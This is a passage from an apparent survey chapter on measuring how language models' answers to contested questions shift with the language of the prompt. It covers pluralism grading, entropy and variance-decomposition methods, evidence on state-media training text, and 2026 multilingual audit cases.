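The first answer mentions a dispute but doesn't describe either position in any detail. The second and third both cover the two rulings completely, but only the third gives the Hanafi and Maliki schools' reason. A reader of the second answer could easily conclude that those schools had overlooked the Prophet's example.

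*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* found a similar gap in book reviews. Models covered far fewer of the human reviewers' perspectives, meaning characteristic combinations of aspects, than of the individual aspects. Matching the share of people who hold each view doesn't close this gap, since a model can give an answer as often as people do and still attach the wrong reasons to it.

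For each reading, graders can record separately whether the answer states the position correctly, gives the main reason for it, and names the right supporters, rather than recording a single yes or no. The second answer then scores two out of two for positions and for supporters, but one out of two for reasons. The evaluator could also compare the number of words each reading gets, though an unfamiliar position may need more explanation than a well-known one.

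Another option is to ask people who hold the reading to rate how well the answer represents them, as OvertonBench does. Their ratings can pick up a dismissive tone or a missing argument that a checklist would overlook. But people can feel represented by an answer that describes their view inaccurately. On the political questions, models that represented more clusters tended to be the ones people had judged more slanted in an earlier study, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. That could be chance, since there were only seven models, but a person may well give a high rating to a reply that simply takes their side.

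It is therefore better to ask two questions. A Hanafi jurist, for example, can judge whether an answer states the Hanafi position correctly and, separately, whether it treats that position fairly alongside the others. A jurist who answers yes to the first and no to the second may have noticed a real imbalance, or may think that no answer is fair unless it says the Hanafi ruling is correct. The jurist's written reasons usually show which is the case, so the evaluator should collect them along with the ratings.

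## Measuring how much the answers change with the language

A tester needs to know how much a model's answers vary within one language before comparing answers across languages. A model that answers a question differently in Spanish and French may be responding to the language, but it may also give different answers to two slightly different wordings of the same question in English.

They often vary a lot. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models. They asked each question with 30 system prompts, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent, and repeated one of the prompts ten times to measure random variation. They then compared both kinds of noise with the spread between the models' average answers:

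NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

A ratio above 1 means that noise moves a model's answer by more than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question, and the highest was 5.56. Adding the two kinds of noise overstates their combined effect if they are independent, so a few of the 49 might fall to 1 or below under a less strict formula. But changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries.

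*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) points out that many studies of cultural alignment assume that a model's measured leaning would persist if the method changed but the meaning stayed the same. The noise-to-signal ratio can test this assumption. To compare languages instead of models, a tester can use the spread between languages as the denominator.

### Entropy and mutual information

The ratio requires numerical answers. For categories, such as "agree" and "disagree", or the rulings of different legal schools, testers can use two measures from information theory. Entropy is how unpredictable the answers are, in bits:

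H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

Here p(r) is the share of replies that give answer r. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, 1 if it splits evenly between two answers, and about 1.58 if it splits evenly between three.

Mutual information is how much of that unpredictability disappears, on average, for someone who knows the language of the question:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

The last term is the average entropy within each language. The table shows two imaginary models that answer 100 variants of a question in each of two languages.

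| | Agrees in first language | Agrees in second language | Agrees overall | Overall entropy | Average entropy within a language | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Model B | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Pooled across languages, the two models' answers have the same distribution. Within each language, though, Model A's answers split 90 to 10, which has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. Language therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about Model A's answer and none about Model B's.

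Mutual information doesn't show the direction of a difference, so a report should give the percentages too. It also comes out above zero by chance in small samples. With eight languages, ten replies in each and three possible answers, a model that ignored the language would still average about 0.13 bits. A tester can find the chance level by shuffling the language labels many times and recalculating. Each shuffle should give all the replies to one wording the same label, because they tend to resemble each other.

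### European values questions in eight languages

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, used these measures to test whether a multilingual model behaves like a polyglot, who has the same opinions in every language, or like a multitude of monolingual speakers with different values. They took their questions from the European Values Study, which human translators had put into each language. The published files paired some questions with the wrong text, so the researchers rematched them. This gave them 142 questions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

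They tested the 24 questions that have five-point answer scales. They put the options in all 120 possible orders, labelled them with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt with nothing, a space or a new line. That makes 720 variants of each question per language, and 5,760 across all languages. They took the option label with the highest first-token probability as the answer. This method gives only one answer per prompt, so none of the variation came from random sampling.

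Labat and colleagues first gave ten of the questions to more than thirty models and calculated how often each model chose its most common answer. Random guessing would score 20%. Only the seven models that scored above 40% received the other 14 questions. Aya Expanse 32B scored 23% despite being built for multilingual use, though this may reflect the first-token method more than the model's written answers. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 59% over all 24 questions, and 77% when the researchers merged the five options into agree, neutral and disagree.

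The table uses the merged options. I(R; L) is the information that language carries, and the final column divides it by the total entropy.

| Model | Total entropy (bits) | Information from language | Information from option order | Language's share of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.187 | 0.211 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.86 | 0.276 | 0.238 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.15 | 0.199 | 0.227 | 17% |
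| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.05 | 0.238 | 0.258 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.06 | 0.353 | 0.260 | 33% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.10 | 0.214 | 0.209 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.258 | 0.261 | 24% |

Language accounts for between a sixth and a third of the variation. Labat and colleagues conclude that it is the most informative of the four things they varied, but in four of the seven models the order of the options provides slightly more information, measured in bits. Their conclusion depends on a normalised score, 2·I(R; X) / (H(R) + H(X)), which is lower for a variable with many values. Some correction is reasonable, because each order has only 48 replies, compared with 720 for each language, and the smaller samples slightly inflate the figure for order. The safest conclusion is that language and option order matter about equally, and that both matter far more than the labels or the end of the prompt.

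#### Which questions split by language

The effect of language varied widely across questions. These are the averages for the seven models on the four questions where language carried the most information and the three where it carried the least.

| Statement | Total entropy | Information from language | Language's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People need a job to develop their talents fully | 1.31 | 0.56 | 43% |
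| Adult children have the main duty to care for a seriously ill parent | 1.24 | 0.43 | 35% |
| Work should always come before spare time | 1.34 | 0.39 | 29% |
| Having children is a duty to society | 1.36 | 0.38 | 28% |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.54 | 0.15 | 28% |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.46 | 0.14 | 30% |
| Men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | 0.32 | 0.12 | 38% |

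The first four questions concern work and family duties. On the last, all seven models most often disagreed in all eight languages. But mutual information can't exceed total entropy, so it must be low when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Language accounts for about the same share of the variation in the bottom three questions as in the top four. The two groups differ mainly in how much the answers vary.

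Comparing only the most common answer in each language can miss differences between languages. Llama 3.1 70B usually agreed in all eight languages that adult children should care for ill parents, but knowing the language still gave 0.27 bits of information about its answer, because the size of the majority varied. On whether work should come first, its most common answer was to agree in two languages, disagree in three and stay neutral in three.

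Labat and colleagues varied how the prompts presented the options but never reworded the questions, so they can't rule out that another equally good Czech translation would change the answers as much as switching to German does. Some questions also differ in content, because each questionnaire was written for its own country. The English one, for example, asks whether employers should prefer "British people" to immigrants. The study appeared in February 2026, but all seven models it tested date from 2024. It is good evidence that the effect of language depends on the question, but it can't show how large the effect is in current models.

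### Dividing up the variance

Open text has no fixed options to count, but if each text gets a score, a tester can divide the variance of the scores among the factors that might explain it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains this method for ratings produced by language models. Each factor has a variance component for how far it shifts all the scores up or down, and each combination of factors has its own component, called an interaction. If a model leaned towards the same side on every topic in Thai, that would be an effect of language, whereas leaning one way on immigration in Thai and the other way on healthcare would be an interaction between language and topic.

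The same tutorial warns that deciding which prompts count as interchangeable is a substantive choice and not a technical one.

#### A scale made from the model's own arguments

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, applied variance decomposition to about 74,000 passages. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including democracy, gender, immigration, public transport and AI regulation. Every model wrote on every topic in every language, which makes 2,464 combinations, or cells. They treated each cell separately:

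1. The model writes ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. One of the English prompts is "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies."
2. An embedding model converts the passages into embeddings.
3. A simple classifier learns to tell the model's passages in favour from its passages against. It gives each text the score s(x) = 2σ(x·β) − 1, where x is the embedding, β is the set of learned weights, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A score near +1 means that the text resembles the case for, and a score near −1 the case against.
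4. The classifier scores the ten neutral passages, and their average is the cell's neutral point.

The researchers did this with three embedding models, put their scores on a common scale and averaged them. The method doesn't require translating the passages or an outside definition of a neutral text on immigration, because each model supplies both ends of the scale in the language being tested.

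#### What the scores show

| Source of variation | Share of total variance | Counted under |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between passages in the same cell | 88.02% | Not systematic |
| Language × topic | 6.42% | Language |
| Topic | 3.13% | Topic |
| Model × language × topic | 1.07% | Model |
| Language | 1.01% | Language |
| Model × language | 0.26% | Model |
| Model × topic | 0.06% | Model |
| Model | 0.04% | Model |

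Only 12% of the variance is systematic. Of the systematic variance, 62% involves language, 26% is due to topic and 12% involves the model, so language explains about five times as much of it as the choice of model.

Nearly all of the language share comes from the interaction between language and topic. On public transport, the neutral point was 1.2 units closer to the case in favor in Chinese than in Portuguese, and the gap had the same direction in all 11 models. On most other topics, the gap between these two languages was smaller or reversed. The widest gap between any two languages was 1.67 units, between Arabic and Japanese on democracy. No language leaned consistently to one side, so averaging over topics would miss most of the effect.

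The models also shared much of the pattern. Amayuelas and colleagues predicted each model's neutral points from the average of the other ten models, and the average correlation was 0.61, so switching models would probably not remove the differences.

The fivefold ratio applies only to this scale, which measures each model against its own extremes and so may hide some differences between models, such as one arguing fiercely and another cautiously. The extremes can also shift between languages. An automated judge found that models hedged the case against more than the case for in every language, but the gap ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 points on a five-point scale. A heavily hedged case against reads more like a neutral text, which could move the neutral point even if the neutral passages stayed the same.

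The 88% is harder to interpret. The ten prompts in a cell differ in the kind of text requested and the aspect of the topic covered, such as the ethics of AI regulation or its economic impact. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the variation to these differences, because it hardly changed when they set the temperature to 0 for five of the models, which removed random sampling. But some of the variation must be measurement error, since the classifier is trained on only 20 passages and separates individual texts only moderately well.

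Averaging ten passages reduces this noise from 88% to 8.8% of the original total, which is still more than the 7.4% that involves language. The result for a single cell, such as one model writing about gender in Thai, is therefore unreliable. When the researchers split the passages into two halves, the neutral points of individual cells correlated at only 0.40 between the halves. Averages over all 11 models are much more reliable, at an estimated 0.93 for the full set of passages.

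#### Language or translation

Claude Opus 4.7 translated the short phrases that make up the prompts, once for each language. All 11 models received the same phrases, so a slanted translation would shift all their answers in the same direction, which would look just like a shared effect of language. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites evidence that machine translation can change a text's stance.

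As a control, the neutral prompts in each cell use five interchangeable expressions, such as "about" and "regarding", so the effect of changing the language can be compared with the effect of swapping synonyms. After correcting for noise, Amayuelas and colleagues found that changing the language moved the neutral point by 0.284 units, changing the expression by 0.163 and changing the model by 0.085. Swapping synonyms therefore had more than half the effect of changing the language and almost twice the effect of changing the model.

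A second translation would probably change several phrases at once. If three phrases each moved the score independently by 0.163, the typical combined shift would be √3 × 0.163, or about 0.28, as large as the effect of language. The audit of the translations makes a shift that large less likely. Two kinds of automated check both flagged 124 of the 1,770 phrases, but none of those were the names of topics or positions, and most were expressions that the control had already varied. Amayuelas and colleagues say that only a second, independent translation could separate the effect of the language from the effect of the wording.

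Human ratings partly support the scale. Three raters judged passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. Their ratings of individual passages correlated with the classifier's at 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between the two people who rated English. Averaging across the passages on each topic raised the correlations to between 0.51 and 0.77. This shows that the scale ranks topics within a language roughly as people do, but not that people would see the same differences between languages, which are the study's main finding. Bilingual raters could check that by comparing neutral texts on one topic in two languages.

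### Averages and the unit of analysis

Other studies have found much smaller effects. *GYROval* gave eleven models the same scenarios in English and Russian, each with a choice between two legitimate courses of action. A model's score changed between languages by an average of 0.029 on one axis of values and 0.036 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change was 0.071. Giving the model a different role, such as advising a person or judging someone else's behaviour, changed the average score by up to 0.22.

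These results are compatible with those of Amayuelas and colleagues, who also found very little overall effect of language. *GYROval*'s scores are averages over 112 scenarios per axis, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out, and the average can differ little between languages even when answers to particular questions differ a lot. *GYROval* also covers only two languages and didn't reword the scenarios.

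The results of the study's significance tests depended on what counted as one observation. The researchers made 22 comparisons between English and Russian, one for each model on each axis. After correction for multiple tests, eleven differences were significant when they counted every response separately, about 3,200 per comparison, but none were when they counted each scenario once. Counting each scenario once is the right method for drawing conclusions about scenarios in general, because the models gave almost the same answer every time they saw the same scenario. In a test of one contested question, each wording should count once, however many times the tester repeats it.

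The choice of model can change the answers more than the language does. On multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) found that one model's answers in different languages agreed more with each other than different models' answers did. Agreement across languages was higher in science and mathematics than in culturally sensitive subjects.

An automated judge that is more accurate in some languages than others can also make a model look inconsistent, even if the model's answers have the same content in every language. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy at judging values differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst languages when the prompt contained only definitions. With a detailed rubric, the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 points to 11.

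### Zaghouani's protocol

Zaghouani proposes a protocol with numerical thresholds for researchers who use multilingual models in the social sciences and humanities. Three of its measures are most relevant to contested questions.

| Measure | What it compares | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Variance between languages with total variance | Investigate above 0.10 |
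| Cohen's kappa for each pair of languages | Agreement on parallel items, beyond what chance would produce | Average of at least 0.60 |
| KL divergence from survey data | Shares of answers in a population with the model's shares | Below 0.1 nats |

These thresholds are hypothetical starting points. Zaghouani hasn't tested them on a large scale and says they need to be calibrated in pilot studies. The worked example, on how Arabic, English and French newspapers frame immigration, is also invented.

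#### The intraclass correlation

The formula is

ICC = σ²_language / (σ²_language + σ²_residual)

An evaluator who applied a threshold of 10% of the variance to single passages would miss the effect that Amayuelas and colleagues found. Language alone accounts for 1% of the variance between passages, and adding its interaction with topic raises this only to 7.4%. Averaging the ten passages in each cell first would reduce the noise, and the same 7.4% would become about 36% of the remaining variance. Because the same data can fall above or below the threshold, evaluators need to specify whether it applies to single passages or averages, and whether interactions with topic count.

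#### Kappa

Kappa corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If a model's answers in two languages match on 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions and chance alone would produce 10 matches, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60. That just passes the threshold, but with only 20 questions the margin of error runs from about 0.25 to 0.95. In Zaghouani's scenario, kappa is 0.72 between English and French and 0.51 between English and Arabic, and he takes the lower value as a sign that the Arabic results are less stable. But with only 30 items, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

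Kappa can also be low when a model is very consistent. Suppose a model agrees with 95 of 100 statements in each of two languages, but disagrees with a different five in each. Its answers match on 90 statements, yet kappa is slightly below zero because chance alone would produce 90.5 matches. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw agreement as well, and calculate kappa between two wordings in the same language. If kappa is only 0.55 between two English wordings, a kappa of 0.51 between English and Arabic is little evidence that the change of language affected the answers.

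#### Divergence from surveys

The third measure is KL divergence, with the population's shares as the first argument and the result in nats (natural logarithms). If 60% of people agree with a statement and the model agrees 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.105 nats, slightly too high to pass. For answers on an ordered scale, Zaghouani also suggests earth mover's distance, which counts a shift from "agree" to "disagree strongly" as larger than one from "agree" to "neutral".

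#### Three tiers of effort

The full protocol is expensive, so Zaghouani divides it into tiers:

- The first takes a few hours. The researcher tries at least three wordings per task, checks agreement between languages on as few as 20 parallel items, and reads some of the model's reasoning for obvious cultural errors.
- The second adds at least two native-speaking annotators per language, who label 100 items. The researcher also checks whether the model handles local names and foods as well as Western ones, and whether a suggested answer in the prompt changes its reply. At least 90% of answers should survive such suggestions.
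- The third adds survey comparisons, variance decomposition and fuller tests of whether the model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

The first tier is a sensible minimum for finding large problems, but 20 items and three wordings are too few to show that a model's answers are stable. An evaluator on a small budget would learn more about a contested question by adding wordings than by adding languages.

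### Asking for answers that are both stable and plural

Zaghouani wants models to give stable answers across languages and benchmarks to accept several defensible answers. These aims can conflict, even within the protocol. If most people in one country agree with a statement and most people in another disagree, a model that matched the survey results in both countries would do well on divergence and badly on kappa. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes research on pluralism and research on consistent values as separate lines of work, which may be why the conflict has received little attention.

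What needs to stay stable depends on the kind of pluralism that the evaluator is testing.

| Aim | What should stay the same across languages | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | The set of readings in each answer | Order, examples and style |
| Steerable pluralism | The position given for a named perspective | Wording and explanation |
| Distributional pluralism, one population | The share of replies that give each reading | The reading in any single reply |
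| Distributional pluralism, a different population for each language | How closely the shares match each population | The shares themselves |

Entropy therefore can't serve as a general measure of inconsistency. Model B, which agreed half the time in both languages, looks unstable if the question should have a single answer, but its answers exactly match an evenly divided population. Model A's pooled answers match that population just as well, but a person who asks in only one language mostly gets one side's answer.

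People also disagree about how consistent answers should be across languages. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), 57% of the medical professionals surveyed in the United States preferred answers adapted to the language, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Language models asked to respond as such professionals overestimated support for consistency and didn't reproduce the differences between countries. Evaluators who want to know what users expect should therefore survey users rather than rely on simulated responses.

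For Overton pluralism, the evaluator can keep the two aims apart by recording which readings appear in each reply, instead of assigning the reply a single position. In a hypothetical set of 100 English and 100 Hebrew replies about the verse on boiling a kid in its mother's milk, every reply endorses the rabbinic reading, but the Karaite reading also appears in 10 of the English replies and 60 of the Hebrew ones. If graders recorded only the position each reply endorsed, the mutual information between language and answer would be zero. The mutual information between language and the presence of the Karaite reading is 0.21 bits.

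## Explaining a difference between languages and judging whether it is a fault

In the hypothetical test on the verse about the kid, the Karaite reading appeared in far more of the Hebrew replies than the English ones. The counts don't show why. The Hebrew wording of the question might make the reading more likely, or the model might be worse at answering questions about the Karaites in English. Hebrew training text might discuss them more, or Hebrew speakers might take the reading more seriously. The evaluator should find the cause before calling the gap a fault, because a better translation, for instance, won't fix a gap that comes from the training text.

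| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The translation changed the question | Use a second, independent translation and several rewordings | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| The model understands or knows less in one language | Ask settled questions on the same topic, then put the missing facts in the prompt | The model gets the settled questions wrong, and the gap closes once it has the facts |
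| The training text differs | Ask matching questions about other countries; if the weights are public, train the model further on the suspect text | The gap appears only on topics that the text covers, and further training widens it |
| Speakers hold different views | Compare the answers with surveys of speakers or with their traditions' own texts | The answers in each language are closest to its own speakers' views |

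Several causes can act at once. Wording is the easiest to test, so it makes sense to test it first and see how much of the difference between languages remains.

### Translated wording

If a model's answers to two independent Spanish translations of a question differ as much as its Spanish and English answers do, wording alone could explain the difference between languages. This is a serious possibility because Amayuelas and colleagues found that swapping synonyms had more than half the effect of switching languages.

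As another check, the tester can ask the question only in English and request half the replies in English and half in Spanish. If the gap remains, the Spanish wording of the question can't be the only cause. If it disappears, the wording may be the cause, or the model may draw on different knowledge when the question is in Spanish.

### Weaker comprehension and missing knowledge

To isolate comprehension, *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) changed only the language of the passage a model read. The questions, reference answers and replies were always in English. The passages were 150 articles from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators work from English into hundreds of languages. Five models read them in English, in Portuguese and in 16 other languages, most of which have far less text online. The main score measured how many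 words a reply shared with the reference answer.

On the more demanding open-ended questions, the average score was 0.456 with English passages and 0.078 (about 17%) lower with passages in the 16 other languages. All five models showed this gap, and it also appeared for articles published after their training data ended, so memorised English articles are unlikely to explain all of it. Languages with fewer digital resources tended to have larger gaps, although Swahili's was smaller than Portuguese's.

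Most of the drop may have little to do with scarce data. Scores were 0.061 lower with Portuguese passages than with English ones, although models usually handle Portuguese well, and the 16 other languages averaged only 0.016 lower than Portuguese. A likely reason is the scoring method. A model wrote the questions and reference answers from the English articles, so a model that reads the English version can reuse the wording of the reference answers, while one that reads Portuguese has to translate and may pick a synonym. But human judgements suggest that part of the gap is real. Raters compared pairs of replies to the same question and preferred the one based on the better-resourced language in 61.6% of the 138 comparisons where they chose a winner.

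Weak comprehension is therefore a plausible explanation for a vague or incomplete answer in Aymara or Fon, but a much less convincing one when a model takes opposite sides in two languages that both have plenty of training text.

A model can also understand a question but fail to recall the facts it needs. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models in 13 languages on about 800 simple questions, such as which country a city or an artist comes from. Models did better in the language of the country concerned. Llama-3-70B got 2.4% of questions wrong in the matching language and 9.9% in the others, while the smaller Llama-3-8B got 4.6% and 25.8% wrong. Several models correctly answered in Arabic that the artist Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, but failed to do so in English. These models are now old, and newer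 ones may have smaller gaps.

A model may leave out a reading because it can't recall it in that language. The evaluator can check by asking about the reading by name, as in "How do Karaites read this verse?" If the model explains the reading accurately in English, it left the reading out of its earlier replies for some other reason.

### Different training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of how government-controlled news affects models' answers. Five of the six concern China.

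The researchers first looked for such news in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared its documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX (1.64%) shared long stretches of wording with these articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the material.

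Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised the state-coordinated articles. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

The most direct evidence of cause comes from an experiment with Llama 2 13B, which has public weights and little Chinese in its training data. Researchers further trained copies of the model, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other web pages. They then asked the models about China's leaders and political system in Chinese. A copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles answered more favourably than the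 original almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had the same effect but more weakly. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and a copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages said that it is, but a copy trained on as many scripted articles called China a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese, and among other languages it was strongest in those with a similar script, such as Japanese.

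The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, and nine research assistants compared the answers in unlabelled pairs, with both answers in the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, which suggests that the answers to Chinese prompts weren't more positive in general. An automated judge found similar or larger gaps for newer models, with 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

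The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the tests on models from 2026, because the original models dated from 2023 and 2024. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, and every current model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese.

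Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive. The experiment shows that such text can shift a small model, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. But together the six studies make training text the best-supported explanation for the difference in answers about China.

#### Pressure on developers

Governments can also influence models through the companies that build them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* finds differences between Chinese and other models that market conditions and technical limits can't fully explain. It suggests that state intervention may be partly responsible but doesn't establish the cause.

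Pressure on developers cannot fully explain why models favour China more in Chinese, because models built outside China do so too. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found the shift in all 11 models it tested, wherever their developers were based, using a scale that corrects for a tendency to agree with any statement. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts framed the topic as the Chinese state does, compared with 5.85% of answers to English prompts. The increase was about the same for every family of models.

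In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek was 40 percentage points more biased in English than in Chinese on a test about the sovereignty of Taiwan. Chinese training text would normally produce the opposite result. The study suggests that the developers may have tuned the English answers for foreign readers, but calls this speculative. An evaluator should check the direction of a gap before attributing it to the training text.

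Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* that both the language and the developer's region affect how favourably models describe political figures. In late 2024, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was. In Chinese, models were more favourable to people who support China's government, and in Russian, to critics of the West. Results in English, French and Spanish were very similar to each other.

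The sharpest contrast in the study is between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were much more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the language and the developer differ in this comparison, so it can't show how much each contributes. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify causes. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so their method can't distinguish a kinder description from a more generous rating of the same description. Waight and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same people compare both answers in one language.

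State media may matter most in languages with little other text. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), they supply up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China.

### Views that speakers hold

A model's answers may differ between languages because the speakers of those languages disagree. The evaluator has to check the direction of the gap as well as its size. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) reports that about 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with almost 40% of Americans. A model that opposes it in 8% of its Danish replies and 40% of its English ones reflects that difference. If the two figures were reversed, the gap would be the same size, but the model would misrepresent both countries.

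Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, compared models with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from over 200 countries made some 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They wrote 460 such dilemmas in English and used Google Translate to put them into another 106 languages. The dilemmas vary age, sex, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives at stake. For each of these six, the researchers recorded how often a model saved one side, such as the young rather than the old. They then calculated the distance between the model's six shares and those of people in the matching countries:

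MIS = √Σ(p_human − p_model)²

The score runs from 0 for a perfect match to √6, or about 2.45. A difference of about 24 percentage points on each of the six gives a score of 0.6, and only three of the 19 models scored below that. GPT-4o Mini did worst, mainly because it nearly always chose the same side where people were divided.

The models' choices varied with the language. Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to animals' lives in one group of languages, including Georgian and Filipino, than in the others. This reflects speakers' views only if Georgians and Filipinos also give more weight to animals' lives than speakers of the other languages do. The choices also varied with the wording. Jin and colleagues had two models answer five rewordings of each dilemma in 14 languages, and in about a quarter of cases at least two of the five answers differed from the rest.

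For most models, the match with people was no worse in languages with fewer speakers. Llama 3.1 70B's distance from people was smaller in Luxembourgish (0.37) than in English (0.58). But the number of people who speak a language is a poor measure of how much text it has online, so this doesn't show that scarce training data is harmless.

Better language skills don't reliably bring a model closer to local values. Rystrøm and colleagues prompted nine models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten people on a topic, and compared the imagined answers with the World Values Survey. In Google's Gemma family, models that did better on language tests also matched the survey better in all four languages. OpenAI's models showed no clear link in Danish or Dutch, and the more capable ones matched the survey less well in English and Portuguese. The best correlations with the survey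 were only about 0.7.

They also checked whether the answers were closer to American or local values. None of the nine models leaned towards American values in Dutch, one did in Danish, and all nine did in Portuguese. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mostly in one country, while Portuguese is spoken in Portugal and Brazil, whose values differ. The results support treating answers in Danish as a rough reflection of Danish views, but they don't support treating answers in Portuguese as a reflection of views in Portugal or Brazil.

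A model's answers can match speakers' opinions and still reflect propaganda. A government that controls the news shapes what people think as well as what they write online, and people may be cautious about telling a pollster what they think of their leaders. If a model's answers about a government match a survey from a country with little press freedom, the evaluator still has to check them against independent evidence.

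### Two cases from September 2026

Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* asks models the same political questions in several languages and publishes the answers. It checks whether each answer is correct and, separately, whether the answers differ. Two cases from its audits of 22 to 26 September 2026 look alike at first, because in each a model answers yes in one language and no in another.

The first question was why Romania annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election. In two of three test rounds, with web search off, Qwen3.7 Plus answered in Russian that the annulment had happened, but in English and Romanian that it hadn't. One English answer was that the election "remains fully intact". The English and Romanian answers were wrong, because a court had annulled the election on 6 December 2024.

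Differences of opinion among speakers cannot justify these denials, because the annulment is a matter of public record. Poor comprehension of English is also an unlikely explanation. When asked a differently worded English question about the same election, Qwen confirmed the annulment in all three rounds. The model evidently had the fact available in English, but the original wording did not elicit it. Three rounds are too few to show how often this happens or whether Russian answers are generally more accurate.

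The other question was whether the label "pro-Russian" fits the National Rally, Marine Le Pen's party in France. In all five rounds, three without search and two with it, Grok 4.6 opened its Ukrainian answer with "yes" and its French answer with "no". Answers in both languages acknowledged the party's ties to Russia. In French, Grok used "pro-Russian" to mean something like acting for the Kremlin, while in Ukrainian it based the label on the party's policy positions and history of ties to Russia.

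This is largely a disagreement about what a word means. A tester could check this by asking two questions that avoid the label: does the party act on behalf of the Russian government, and has it supported closer relations with Russia? If Grok gives the same answers in both languages, its account of the party is consistent and only its use of the label varies. Either use is defensible, and Ukrainians and French people may well use the term differently. But a reader who sees only the opening word gets a verdict that depends on a definition, and can't tell that Grok gives the opposite verdict in another language. Policy Genome notes that the result doesn't prove deliberate targeting of readers.

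Web search can also cause answers to differ between languages. The saved search results included Russian state or state-linked media for 14 of 98 Russian answers and none of the 98 matching English ones. This doesn't show that the models relied on those pages. Repeating the question with search off, as Policy Genome did when asking about the National Rally, shows whether the difference depends on search.

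Many questions produce no difference between languages. In the audits, all seven models gave equivalent answers in every language when asked whether the US president can cancel or postpone the 2026 congressional elections, and whether non-citizens vote in large enough numbers to change federal election results.

### The case for the same answer everywhere

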